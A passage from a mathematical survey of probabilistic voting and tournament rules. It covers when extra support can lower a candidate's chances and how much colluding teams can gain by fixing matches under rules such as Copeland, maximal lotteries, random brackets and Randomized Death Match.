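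These figures are probably too high for real elections, because ballots generated this way produce a Condorcet winner less often than real ballots do. The test also assumes that each liar knows all the other ballots, which few voters do. But it leaves out lies by groups and gambles like the one by the voter with utilities of 10, 3 and 0.

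## Can winning more support lower a candidate's chances?

Winning more support can lower a candidate's chances under both the weighted and unweighted versions of maximal lotteries, but not under the Copeland rule, the Schwartz rule, the iterative Condorcet rule or the voting caterpillar.

The four-candidate cycle shows the normal case, where more support does not lower a candidate's chances. Three voters rank the candidates a > d > b > c, b > d > c > a and c > a > b > d, and candidate d beats only c. Voter 3 then moves d up one place, to c > a > d > b, so d now also beats b by two votes to one.

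| Rule | d's chance before | d's chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score Copeland | 0 | 1/2 |
| Proportional Copeland | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Schwartz | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Maximal lottery, unweighted and weighted | 0 | 1/3 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Voting caterpillar | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Candidate d takes b's old place in the cycle, so the last column shows the figures b had before. No rule lowers d's chance of winning here, but the Schwartz rule doesn't raise it either, because all four candidates stay in the top cycle.

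### Why the Copeland and Schwartz rules are monotonic

Suppose x wins a match that it had lost to y, and no other result changes.

Under the proportional Copeland rule, if x's loss to y becomes a win, x's probability rises by exactly 2/(m(m − 1)), where m is the number of candidates, and y's falls by the same amount. Altman and Kleinberg call such a rule strictly monotonic because an extra win always raises a candidate's probability.

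Under the top-score rule, x's score goes up and no other candidate's does. If x was one of k joint leaders, it now leads alone and its chance rises from 1/k to 1. If x was not a leader, its chance was 0, so it could not fall.

The Schwartz rule picks a winner at random from the top cycle, the set of competitors that can reach every other competitor through a chain of wins. If x is outside the top cycle, its chance of winning is already zero and cannot fall. If x is inside, its chance would fall if x dropped out or if the cycle grew and left x with a smaller share.

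- A chain from x to another competitor never has to come back to x, so it never needs y's old win over x. All of x's chains survive, and x stays in the top cycle.
- Suppose v is in the top cycle after the change. Then v has a chain to x, and that chain can stop as soon as it gets to x, so it does not use x's new win over y. The chain therefore existed before. Since x could already reach everyone, so could v, which means that v was in the top cycle all along.

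The top cycle can only shrink or stay the same, and x's equal share of it can only rise or stay the same.

The iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar are both monotonic. Each amounts to picking a random order of the competitors and then following a fixed procedure, so it is enough to show that when x gains a victory, it still wins under every order in which it won before. In the caterpillar, the matches before x enters do not involve x, so x meets the same reigning winner, beats it again, and goes on to beat everyone who comes later. Under the iterative rule, x won when it beat everyone still in the running, and it still beats them all. Nobody else can win sooner, because x's new victory adds no wins to any other competitor's record.

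Pennock and colleagues use the same kind of argument for Randomized Death Match, a rule that repeatedly picks two remaining teams at random and eliminates the loser of their match. For any fixed sequence of pairs, a team that gains an extra win survives at least as long as it did before. They leave open whether a rule based on PageRank, the method that scores web pages by the scores of the pages linking to them, is monotonic. In the four-candidate cycle, candidate a's chance of winning under the PageRank rule is 4/13 whether a beats d or loses to d, so a could throw the match without lowering its chance.

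### A gain that costs a candidate its lead

Weighted maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity with only three candidates. Suppose seven voters cast three ballots a b c, two ballots b c a, one ballot c a b and one ballot c b a. If the last voter raises a above b and votes c a b instead, a's chance of winning falls.

| | a over b | b over c | c over a | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
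| Before | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| After | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |

Candidate a has gained a vote against b and lost nothing anywhere, yet its chance falls from 0.60 to 0.43.

In the game between two parties, a larger margin for a over b makes b a riskier choice, so both parties name b less often. Since b is the only candidate that beats c, c becomes safer to name, which makes a riskier because c beats a. In the three-cycle formula, a's probability is the margin of b over c divided by the sum of all three margins. Raising a's margin over b increases only the denominator, so a's probability falls.

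The loss can be much larger than this. In the earlier 100-voter election, 97 voters prefer a to b, and a wins with probability 0.02. If 46 of those voters had ranked b just above a instead, a would have beaten b by only 51 votes to 49, but its probability of winning the election would have been 0.25.

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) calls the failure a known pathology of maximal lotteries, citing Fishburn (1984).

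### What an extra vote does guarantee

In the seven-voter election, a's chance is three times b's both before and after the change. This is an instance of relative monotonicity, the general result that if x gains on y, the ratio of x's probability to y's cannot fall.

Let M be the margin matrix before the change and M′ the matrix after it, with x's margin over y larger by δ and all the other contests as they were. Let p be a maximal lottery for M and p′ one for M′. Each is maximal in its own election, so each has a non-negative expected margin there against the other:

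pᵀMp′ ≥ 0 and p′ᵀM′p ≥ 0.

Now add the two. Because M is skew-symmetric, p′ᵀMp is minus pᵀMp′, and these terms cancel. Only the part that comes from the changed contest remains:

δ · (p′(x) · p(y) − p′(y) · p(x)) ≥ 0.

So p′(x) · p(y) is at least p(x) · p′(y), which is the claim about ratios whenever y has a positive chance of winning in each election. The proof holds even if the maximal lottery is not unique, and it also works for the unweighted version, where winning the match changes the entry from −1 to 1.

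The guarantee covers x's standing against y alone, and a third candidate may take probability from both of them, as c does above. But one kind of gain is safe under the weighted version. If a voter moves x from last place to first, x gains the same amount on every rival, and adding up the terms for all the rivals gives

p′(x) · (1 − p(x)) ≥ p(x) · (1 − p′(x)),

which simplifies to p′(x) ≥ p(x). A half-hearted improvement is therefore more dangerous to a candidate than a complete one. When the seventh voter moves a from last place to second, a's chance drops to 3/7. When the voter moves a all the way to first, a becomes the Condorcet winner.

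With an odd number of voters, the set of candidates that have a chance is also monotonic. Suppose x had a chance under p but has none under p′. By the inequality above, p′(y) is then also 0. A lottery that never draws x or y has the same expected margins before and after the change, so p′ was already maximal before it. But an odd number of voters gives only one maximal lottery, so p′ equals p, which contradicts x having a chance under p.

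Gaining support can lower a candidate's chance of winning but never reduce it to zero. This can happen only if there is a majority cycle both before and after the change. A candidate that loses to an existing Condorcet winner already has zero chance, and if the change creates a Condorcet winner, it must be the candidate that gained support, which is then certain to win.

### The unweighted version fails with six teams

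The three-candidate example depends on the size of the margins, so it does not apply to the unweighted maximal lottery, which gives 1/3 to each member of any three-cycle. The unweighted lottery also violates monotonicity, but the smallest example has six candidates. The two tournaments below differ only in the result between a and d.

| Team | Beats | Chance if d beats a | Chance if a beats d |
|---|---|---|---|
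| a | b, c | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| b | c, d, f | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| c | d, e | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| d | e, f | 1/5 | 0 |
| e | a, b, f | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| f | a, c | 0 | 1/9 |

Team a's chance falls from 1/5 to 1/9 if it beats d instead of losing to d. When d beats a, the uniform lottery over teams a to e is maximal. Each of these five teams wins two and loses two of its matches against the other four, so the lottery has an expected margin of 0 against each of them. Its expected margin against f is 1/5, because three of the five beat f and two lose to it.

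Suppose a beats d. Teams a, b and f form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats f and f beats a. Team e beats all three, all three beat c, and c beats e, so e, c and the trio form a larger cycle. The maximal lottery gives 1/3 each to e, c and the trio, and the trio's share splits equally, so a, b and f get 1/9 each. The lottery picks a team that beats d (a, b or c) with probability 5/9 and one that loses to d (e or f) with probability 4/9, so d gets probability zero. Each tournament has only one maximal lottery, so a cannot do better under a different one.

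The cause is the same as in the seven-voter election. Team d beats e and f, which both beat a. Once d loses to a, it drops out of the lottery, so e and f become more likely to win and a becomes less likely.

With only five teams, an extra win cannot lower a team's chance. If no team is undefeated, a lottery over three teams gives each of them 1/3, and all five teams can have a chance in only two cases. Either every team wins two matches and gets 1/5, or the tournament has the shape just described, with chances of 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9. A team whose chance had fallen would have to end up with 1/5 or 1/9. But if any one of such a team's wins were reversed, some other team would cover that team, so its chance before the win was 0.

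The example carries over to elections. McGarvey's construction gives 30 voters whose rankings produce the tournament in which d beats a. Adding a 31st voter who ranks a above d cuts d's margin over a to 1. One of the original 30 ranks d first and a second. If that voter swaps the two, a beats d, and a's chance of winning falls to 1/9.

### How much does the failure matter?

A rule that violates monotonicity can give a team a reason to lose on purpose. In the six-team example, team a improves its chances by deliberately losing to team d, provided it can foresee the other results. Pennock and colleagues write that violations "should be seen as quite severe", and this seems right for sport, because a team controls its own effort and can act alone.

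A candidate in an election cannot deliberately lose a vote, and voters care about the whole lottery, not just one candidate's chance of winning. In the seven-voter election, suppose the last voter's honest ranking is c a b. Reporting it instead of c b a lowers the chance of a, the voter's second choice, but it also raises the chance of c, the favourite, from 1/5 to 3/7 and lowers that of b, the last choice, from 1/5 to 1/7. The voter is therefore better off under any utilities that fit the ranking.

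That defence fails for a's own supporters. After the change, the seven ballots are three a b c, two b c a and two c a b. If one of the a b c voters votes b a c instead, a's margin over b goes back down to 1 and the lottery goes back to 3/5, 1/5, 1/5. This raises the chance of a, the voter's favourite, from 3/7 to 3/5 and more than halves the chance of c, their last choice. Again, the voter is better off under any utilities that fit their ranking. Persuading such a voter to move a from second place back to first would therefore harm both a and the voter.

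Holliday and colleagues looked for such failures in 1,399 sets of real rankings, each with four candidates and about 17 voters on average. They tested a relative of the weighted maximal lottery that developers use to train language models on human preferences. It solves the same game with a penalty for departing from a reference lottery, and as the penalty's weight τ goes to 0, the results approach maximal lotteries. They counted a set of rankings as sensitive if one voter could change some probability by at least 0.01. At τ = 0.01, about 5% of the sensitive sets contained a failure of at least 0.01, and at τ = 0.1 none did. Between 13 and 332 sets were sensitive, depending on the settings, so the failures at τ = 0.01 affected at most about 1% of all sets. In one case, though, a single voter moved a candidate up and its probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

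A heavy enough penalty removes the problem. Holliday and colleagues prove that the rule is monotonic for all strict rankings exactly when τ is at least 1/8. But the penalty leaves every candidate in the reference lottery with some chance of winning, so the rule is no longer Condorcet consistent. At τ = 1/8, with two candidates and an even reference lottery, a candidate who beats the other by 51 votes to 49 is chosen with a probability of only about 0.52. The developers of the training method reported results for τ = 0.008, far below the threshold.

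The rarity of these violations will satisfy only those who judge a rule by how often it goes wrong. Holliday and colleagues quote a passage by Holliday and the philosopher Eric Pacuit describing people who see even a rare violation as a sign that the method picks winners on a mistaken principle. That seems too harsh for maximal lotteries. Their principle is that no other lottery's draw should be preferred on average, and the example shows that this aim can conflict with a candidate's interest in each extra vote. But the rule's defenders often rely on a theorem that derives maximal lotteries from a short list of axioms, and Holliday and colleagues reasonably argue that those axioms are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity.

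Research on match-fixing has mostly required tournament rules to be monotonic. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* describes a line of research that keeps both monotonicity and Condorcet consistency and relaxes the protection against collusion instead. One exception is a non-monotonic rule mentioned in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (2023), under which no group of colluding teams, however large, can raise its combined chance of winning by more than 2/3. Later researchers found monotonic, Condorcet-consistent rules that keep the combined gain below some limit smaller than 1 for every group size, so such a limit does not require giving teams a reason to lose.

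## How much can two competitors gain by fixing their match?

At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany and Austria met in the last match of a group from which two of four teams would advance. Algeria, their rival for the two places, had already finished its matches. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* recounts that a heavy defeat would have eliminated Austria, and a draw or a defeat would have eliminated West Germany, so a narrow West German win would take both teams through and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored early, and the teams hardly competed after that. Nobody formally investigated the match, but many fans were sure the teams had colluded and remember it as the "disgrace of Gijón". World Cup organisers now start the final matches of each group at the same time, so that teams know less about which result would suit them.

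Monotonicity does not prevent such deals, because it ensures only that a team cannot raise its own chance of winning the tournament by losing a match. A team may still agree to lose if its partner's chance rises by more than its own falls. The two might plan to split the prize money. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) gives the example of a company that sponsors two teams in a video-game tournament and cares only that one of them wins. A competitor can deliberately lose any of its own matches but cannot affect anyone else's, whereas a voter has a small influence on every contest.

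### Why no Condorcet-consistent rule can keep the gain below one third

Suppose two teams reverse the result of their match and every other result stays the same. Their joint gain is their combined chance of winning the tournament afterwards minus their combined chance before. If one team's chance rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.2, the joint gain is 0.3.

In a three-cycle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Any two of these teams can make one of them undefeated. If c loses to a on purpose, for example, a beats everyone, and a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect a with certainty. Suppose that under some rule no pair can ever gain more than g. Each pair must then start with a combined chance of at least 1 − g. Adding up the three pairs counts every team twice, so

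2 ≥ 3(1 − g),

which means that g is at least 1/3. The same argument works in any larger field in which three such teams beat everyone else. It does not assume that the rule is neutral or monotonic.

If two competitors can raise their joint chance of winning a €900,000 prize by 1/3, fixing their match gains them €300,000 on average. To deter them, the fine multiplied by the probability of detection must exceed that sum. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* concludes that even the best rule may need heavy penalties, on the order of what an Olympic gold medal is worth to an athlete.

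Real teams' uncertainty about results cannot make a rule more open to manipulation. The expected gain from a deal is an average of its gains over the possible sets of results, so a limit that holds for every set also holds for the average. Uncertainty might make a rule safer, because the argument for 1/3 depends on a partner who is sure to become undefeated. The same paper leaves open how low the gain could go if every match had some minimum chance of an upset.

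### How exposed the main rules are

Under the top-score Copeland rule, which gives the title to a team with the most wins, two teams can gain almost the maximum possible by fixing their match. Put an odd number m of teams in a circle and let each beat the (m − 1)/2 teams that follow it clockwise. All the teams then have the same number of wins, and however the rule breaks the tie, some two neighbours have a combined chance of at most 2/m of taking the title. If the first of them, going clockwise, deliberately loses to the second, the second has more wins than any other team and takes the title, so the pair gains at least 1 − 2/m. With 21 teams, one fixed match can raise a pair's chance from about 10% to 100%. When m is even, a circle of m − 1 teams plus one team that loses every match gives a gain of at least 1 − 2/(m − 1).

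The other rules do badly in the larger version of the four-candidate cycle, where m teams are ranked so that each beats every team below it, except that the bottom team beats the top one. If the bottom team loses that match on purpose, the top team becomes undefeated.

- Under the Schwartz rule, all m teams are in the top cycle. The pair starts with a chance of 2/m and gains 1 − 2/m.
- Under the iterative Condorcet rule, the pair misses the title only if the top team goes before the bottom one while other teams remain. The pair starts with slightly more than 1/2 and gains 1/2 − 1/(m(m − 1)).
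- In the voting caterpillar, the top team wins if it enters after the bottom team, unless the two meet in the opening match, and the bottom team has its usual 1/m. The pair gains 1/2 − (m − 2)/(m(m − 1)). The theorem in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* has m − 3 in place of m − 2, but its proof gives m − 2, which also fits the four-team figures.

These figures are lower bounds on each rule's exposure, since some other tournament might be worse.

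The unweighted maximal lottery handles this kind of deal as well as any Condorcet-consistent rule can. Suppose x has lost only to y. Let B be the set of teams that beat y, and let R be the set of other teams except x and y. Let p(B) and p(R) be the total chances of the teams in each set.

1. A draw from the lottery beats x only if it is y, and it loses to x if it comes from B or R. The lottery cannot have a negative margin against x, so p(y) is at least p(B) + p(R). It follows that y has some chance, because otherwise x would win with certainty, and y beats x.
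2. The lottery's margin is exactly 0 against any team that it might draw, including y. A draw beats y if it comes from B and loses if it is x or comes from R, so p(B) = p(x) + p(R). B has some chance, because otherwise y would win with certainty, and somebody beats y.
3. Now let the opponent be a random member of B, drawn in proportion to the lottery. The margin is again 0. Here x wins, y loses, B breaks even against itself, and R adds at most p(R). So p(y) is at most p(x) + p(R), which equals p(B).

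Steps 1 and 3 can both hold only if R has no chance of winning, and then x, y and B each have a 1/3 chance. If y loses to x on purpose, the pair's combined chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 1.

The gain from other deals is harder to limit. In the previous section's six-team tournament, where a beats d, the unweighted lottery picks team a with probability 1/9 and team d with probability 0. If a loses to d on purpose, both teams' chances rise to 1/5. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) studies this lottery under another name, but does not prove any limit below 1 on the gain from deals that leave every team with a defeat.

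Altman and Kleinberg define a milder test, which counts a deal as a problem only if it raises one partner's chance of winning without lowering the other's. The test suits selfish teams that cannot pay each other. The Schwartz rule, the iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar all pass it for pairs. To see why the Schwartz rule does, suppose y throws a match to x and a third team z drops out of the top cycle as a result. Then z must have relied on a chain of wins that included y's win over x. The part of that chain from z to y is unchanged, so z can still reach y. If y could still reach everyone, z could too. So y must also have dropped out of the top cycle, which means it has lost its own chance of winning.

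The Schwartz rule passes the test for coalitions of any size, but the caterpillar fails it for trios. In the four-candidate cycle, b can lose to d on purpose while d loses to c. The chance of winning stays at 1/4 for b and 1/12 for d, and rises from 1/4 to 5/12 for c.

### Three rules that reach one third

*Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* shows that a random single-elimination bracket never lets a pair gain more than 1/3. The rule places the teams at random in the bracket, fills any empty places with dummy teams that lose to everyone, and uses the round-robin results to decide each match.

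The four-candidate cycle illustrates the idea of the proof. The first round has three possible draws. If a meets c and b meets d, then c knocks out a and loses the final to b. If c lost to a on purpose, a would win the title. In the other two draws, c loses to b or d in the first round and never faces a, so the deal helps in one draw out of three.

In general, suppose y beats x but is willing to lose to it. The deal can help only in a draw where the two meet and y, after beating x, would fail to win the title. Call such a draw bad. At least one of the opponents that y would meet after x must be able to beat it, so let k be the last of these. Cut the bracket into sections of the size that x and y must each win before they meet. The proof turns the bad draw into two harmless ones:

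- Swap x's section with k's. Now y meets k and loses before it can reach x.
- Swap y's section with k's, so that y takes k's old place. If y still gets as far as meeting x, it beats x and everyone after that, and the pair takes the title without a deal.

Each swap must turn different bad draws into different harmless draws, and the second swap needs some extra exchanges of smaller sections to ensure this. After one swap, k is due to meet y before x, and after the other, k is due to meet x before y, so no harmless draw can come from both. There are therefore at least two harmless draws for every bad one, so at most a third of all draws are bad.

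The limit applies only while the draw is unknown. Once the organisers publish it, a pair with a bad draw can raise their combined chance of winning the title from zero to one by fixing their match, so the paper suggests releasing brackets as late as possible. However, ticket sales and travel plans are reasons to release them earlier.

Randomized King of the Hill, which repeatedly picks a random team and removes it along with every team it beats, also meets the 1/3 limit. Schvartzman and colleagues prove this by looking at when the rule first picks x, y or a team that beats at least one of them. If x and y are the only such teams left, one of them will win whatever the result of their match. Otherwise at least three such teams are left, each equally likely to be picked. If the rule picks one other than x or y, it removes x or y or both, so their match no longer matters. Reversing the match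 can therefore help the pair only if the rule picks a particular one of them, which has probability at most 1/3.

This rule never elects a covered team, whereas a knockout bracket can. A bracket also eliminates a team after a single loss. Schvartzman and colleagues point out that Spain lost its opening group match at the 2010 World Cup and still won the tournament.

Randomized Death Match, which repeatedly picks two surviving teams and eliminates the loser of their match, meets the same limit. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* credits the rule and the first proof that it meets this limit to *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*.

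The table gives the joint gains from two deals in the four-candidate cycle, where each deal would make one partner undefeated.

| Rule | c loses to a on purpose | a loses to b on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score Copeland | 1/2 | 0 |
| Proportional Copeland | 0 | 0 |
| Schwartz | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Voting caterpillar | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random bracket | 1/3 | 0 |
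| King of the hill | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Death match | 1/3 | 2/9 |

### Giving up certainty for an undefeated team

The proportional Copeland rule is immune to match-fixing by coalitions of any size, because a match between two members adds the same amount to the coalition's combined chance of winning whoever wins it. Its drawback is that an undefeated team has only a 2/m chance of winning the tournament. Altman and Kleinberg ask how much a rule can raise that chance if fixing a match must never change the partners' combined chance of winning.

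If a rule must resist match-fixing by trios as well as pairs, the best possible guarantee for a team that beats all the others is a 2/m chance of winning. The proof assumes that the rule ignores the teams' names, because averaging any rule over all renamings makes it do so. Suppose the teams form a strict order of strength, and the strongest of three neighbours loses on purpose to the weakest. The three now form a cycle, and each other team beats all of them or loses to all of them, so the rule must give them equal chances. Because the rule resists fixing, the trio's total chance, t, is unchanged, so each team now has t/3. The two teams that fixed the match also have the same total as before, 2t/3, so the middle team had t/3 before the fix. Every team between the top and bottom therefore has the average of its two neighbours' chances, and the chances rise in equal steps from bottom to top.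 Since they cannot be negative and sum to at most 1, the top team has at most 2/m.

If no pair can gain by fixing their match, the known upper bound on the winning chance a rule can guarantee an undefeated team is 2/3. Suppose three teams beat everyone else and form a cycle among themselves, and let α be the guaranteed chance. Any two of the three can make one of them undefeated by fixing their match, so their combined chance must already be at least α. Each team belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' chances add up to at most 2, and α is at most 2/3.

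Altman and Kleinberg used linear programs to find the highest chance of winning that a rule can guarantee an undefeated team in small tournaments, if no pair can ever gain by fixing their match. Some of the rules they allowed may choose no winner.

| Requirements on the rule | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams | 6 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title may go unawarded | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| The same, and monotonic, or never elects a winless team, or both | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
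| Always awards the title | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.620 |
| Always awards it, monotonic | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.551 |
| Always awards it, never elects a winless team | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.538 |
| Always awards it, with both conditions | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| Proportional Copeland (2/m) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.333 |

The best rules for pairs seem to be much better than the proportional Copeland rule once there are five or more teams, but they were solved numerically for particular sizes, and the paper gives no formula for other sizes. The figure of 2/3 for four teams comes from an odd rule under which an undefeated team wins with probability 2/3, and with the remaining probability nobody wins. If three teams form a cycle and all beat the fourth, they win with probability 1/3 each. In a four-team cycle, each team has the same chance of winning as under the caterpillar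 rule.

A committee that holds only one of its possible head-to-head votes might accept a rule like this, since nobody would know that the losing candidate was a Condorcet winner. In sport everyone would know, and *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* reasonably requires that an undefeated team always win.

### Teams that care more about their own chances

The joint gain treats a team as equally happy whether it or its partner wins. Most teams are more selfish than that, and the partner may not share the prize or officials may punish the deal. Pennock and colleagues therefore introduce a selfishness parameter, λ, and assume that a pair makes a deal only if its joint gain is more than λ times what the sacrificing team gives up. Equivalently, the partner must gain more than (λ + 1) times the sacrifice. At λ = 0 only the joint gain matters, and as λ grows without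 limit the condition becomes Altman and Kleinberg's milder test.

In the three-cycle, if a loses to b on purpose, a gives up p(a) and b gains 1 − p(b). A monotonic rule that prevents this deal must satisfy 1 − p(b) ≤ (λ + 1) · p(a), and the other two deals give similar conditions. Adding the three conditions gives 2 ≤ λ + 1, so no monotonic Condorcet-consistent rule can prevent every deal when λ is below 1. Pennock and colleagues extend the result to rules that are not monotonic.

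A rule that looks safe on one measure can look poor on the other. The table uses eight teams ranked by strength. Each team beats every team below it, except that the bottom team beats the top one and is willing to lose that match on purpose. The last column is the top team's gain divided by the bottom team's sacrifice, and λ must be at least that number minus 1 to prevent the deal.

| Rule | Top team's chance | Bottom team's chance | Joint gain | Gain per unit of sacrifice |
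|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 7 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 0.482 | 0.036 | 0.482 | 14.5 |
| Voting caterpillar | 0.482 | 0.125 | 0.393 | 4.1 |
| Unweighted maximal lottery | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2 |
| Random bracket | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | no limit |
| Death match | 0.750 | 0.036 | 0.214 | 7 |
| King of the hill | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 |

The bracket has one of the smallest joint gains, but the bottom team can never win, so it loses nothing by helping another team. The entries for the Schwartz rule, the iterative rule, the caterpillar and the death match all grow with the number of teams. King of the hill does well here but fails when five teams are in a strict order except that the two weakest both beat the strongest. The weakest team has no chance of winning because the fourth covers it, so it loses nothing by deliberately losing to the strongest, whose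 chance then rises from 2/5 to 1/2. The unweighted maximal lottery fails in the six-team example above, where both partners gain.

Pennock and colleagues used a linear program to show that rules for λ = 1 exist for up to six teams, and they conjecture that one exists for every size. In the four-candidate cycle, such a rule could give chances of 4/9 to a, 3/9 to c, 2/9 to b and 0 to d. Here c has a larger chance than b, although b has twice as many wins, because c could make a undefeated by throwing their match. To discourage this, the rule gives c a chance of winning that it would lose by doing so.

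### The results of September 2026

Ding and colleagues compare these measures with a multiplicative one, which asks by what factor δ a pair can raise its combined chance. They show that a guarantee on selfishness is the strongest of the three:

- A team can sacrifice at most the chance it has. So if no joint gain exceeds λ times the sacrifice, no pair can raise its combined chance by more than a factor of 1 + λ.
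- A combined chance cannot exceed 1. So if no pair can raise its chance by more than a factor of δ, no joint gain exceeds 1 − 1/δ.

The converse of each statement is false. The bracket limits a pair's joint gain to 1/3, but some pairs can raise their combined chance of winning from 0 to a positive number, so no constant factor bounds their gain.

In a three-cycle, some pair has a joint winning probability of at most 2/3 and can raise it to 1 by fixing their match, so δ is at least 3/2 for every Condorcet-consistent rule. The best factor proved before was 7/2. Ding and colleagues prove that the death match achieves exactly 3/2, which also implies that a pair's joint gain under that rule is at most 1/3.

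The proof works by induction on the number of teams. Suppose x beats y in the real tournament, but loses to y on purpose under the deal. We need to show that 3/2 times the pair's real chance of winning is at least its chance after the deal. If the first team eliminated is an outsider, a smaller tournament remains, where the claim already holds. If the first team eliminated is x or y, their match no longer matters, and the deal has changed only how likely each elimination was. The deal gives x one more possible defeat and y one fewer, so only the extra case in which x goes out first could break the bound.

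1. If x is undefeated, the pair's real chance is already 1.
2. If x has at least two defeats, 3/2 times that number is at least the number plus one, which covers the extra case.
3. If x has lost only to z, and z is undefeated, the pair has no chance either way. If z has lost to someone, the death match might eliminate z first. That leaves x undefeated in the real tournament and the pair certain to win. The surplus there is at least 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, and the shortfall from the extra case is at most 1/2.

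For selfish teams, the first rule whose λ stays the same for any number of teams dates from 2025 and needs λ = 11. Ding and colleagues cut this to 2 with a new rule. It scores each team by its wins and by the strength of the teams it has beaten, with every extra win tripling a team's strength. It adds a bonus for blockers, which are teams that have beaten a one-loss team and could make that team undefeated by giving the match away. The rule then divides the scores by a fixed number to obtain probabilities and shares any remaining probability equally. The bonus raises a blocker's own chance of winning, so the blocker loses more by giving the match away.

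In the four-candidate cycle, a and b have one loss each. Their blockers are c, which beat a, and a, which beat b. The rule's formula assigns winning probabilities of 63/143 to a, 29/143 to b, 38/143 to c and 13/143 to d. If c deliberately loses to a, a's probability rises by 80/143 and c's falls by 38/143. The gain is about 2.1 times the loss, below the limit of 3.

The rule does less well on other measures. In the family of large tournaments that Ding and colleagues use to show that λ = 2 is exact for the rule, a blocker has about a 0.29 chance of winning and its partner about 0.13. Fixing their match makes it certain that one of them wins, a joint gain of about 0.58, far above the bracket's 1/3. The rule can also elect a team that has lost every match, because every team receives part of the equal share. It is still unknown whether any rule works for every number of teams when λ is between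 1 and 2.

### Coalitions of three or more

Larger groups can gain more. Suppose 2k − 1 teams are in a circle and each beats the next k − 1. Any team and the k − 1 teams that beat it can fix their matches to make that team undefeated, so it wins for certain under any Condorcet-consistent rule. Without fixing, the winning chances of these 2k − 1 groups add up to k, because each team is in k groups, so some group has a chance of at most k/(2k − 1). That group can therefore gain at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1). This lower bound is 1/3 for pairs and 2/5 for trios, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows.

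No known rule achieves 2/5 for trios. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* proves that a trio can gain at most 31/60 under the death match, and gives a five-team tournament in which a trio goes from 29/60 to 1. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) presents a rule that reduces this limit to 1/2 while keeping the 1/3 limit for pairs. The rule elects an undefeated team if there is one. If there is none, and no group of three or fewer could create one by fixing matches, it draws uniformly from the whole field. Otherwise it concentrates the probability on the teams that could take part in such a deal, of which there are at most six.

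They also show how to extend a good rule for small tournaments to large ones. The method splits a large field into groups at random, draws a finalist from each group's top cycle, and applies the small rule to the finalists. Suppose a rule for 25 teams always chose from the top cycle, and three teams could gain at most 2/5 by fixing matches among themselves. The extended rule would then keep that gain below 1/2 in every larger field.

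The bracket and king of the hill give little protection against big coalitions. Suppose eight teams are in a strict order, except that the bottom team beats the top one. The seven teams below the top can make the bottom team undefeated by losing to it, which raises their combined chance of winning from 1/7 to 1 under the bracket and from 1/4 to 1 under king of the hill. Mikšaník and colleagues reduce the problem by using brackets in which d teams meet at a time. A team that beats the other d − 1 advances, and if there is none, the rule picks one of the d at random. For coalitions of any fixed size, this keeps the gain below a limit under 1 however many teams enter, but the limits they prove are high. The lowest for trios is about 0.81, with five teams meeting at a time.

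Schvartzman and colleagues used the unweighted maximal lottery to prove that no rule can hold coalitions of every size to a gain of 1/2. They replace each team in a small tournament with a large circle of teams that all have the same results against everyone outside the circle. If a rule limits every coalition to 1/2 in the enlarged tournament, then as the circles grow, each circle's total chance of winning approaches the chance that the maximal lottery gives the team it replaced. So if any rule could meet the limit, the maximal lottery would meet it too, but it does not.

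Under the maximal lottery, three teams out of six can gain more than 1/2 by fixing a match. Suppose d beats only a and c in the previous section's six-team example. The lottery then gives 1/3 each to c and e, 1/9 each to a, b and f, and nothing to d. If e loses to d on purpose, then e, b and d form a cycle, every other team loses to two of them, and each of the three has a 1/3 chance of winning. Their combined chance rises from 4/9 to 1, a gain of 5/9. By working back through the construction, Schvartzman and colleagues find that with 1,878 teams, no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit the gain of every coalition of up to 939 teams to 1/2.

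A coalition that makes one of its members, x, undefeated must include every team that beats x. A team drawn from the maximal lottery is at least as likely to beat x as to lose to it, so x and the teams that beat it start with a combined chance of at least 1/2, and the coalition can gain at most 1/2 under this lottery. To limit the gain from every deal, Schvartzman and colleagues combine the lottery with a uniform draw. Their rule elects an undefeated team if there is one. Otherwise it uses the maximal lottery with probability 2/3 and picks a team uniformly at random with probability 1/3. Making a team undefeated then gains a coalition at most 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3. Any other deal leaves the uniform draw unchanged, so it can gain at most 2/3, the probability of using the lottery. This is the non-monotonic rule mentioned in the previous section, and its limit of 2/3 holds for coalitions of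 every size.

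## How do the rules cope with clones, merged electorates, dominated candidates and absent voters?

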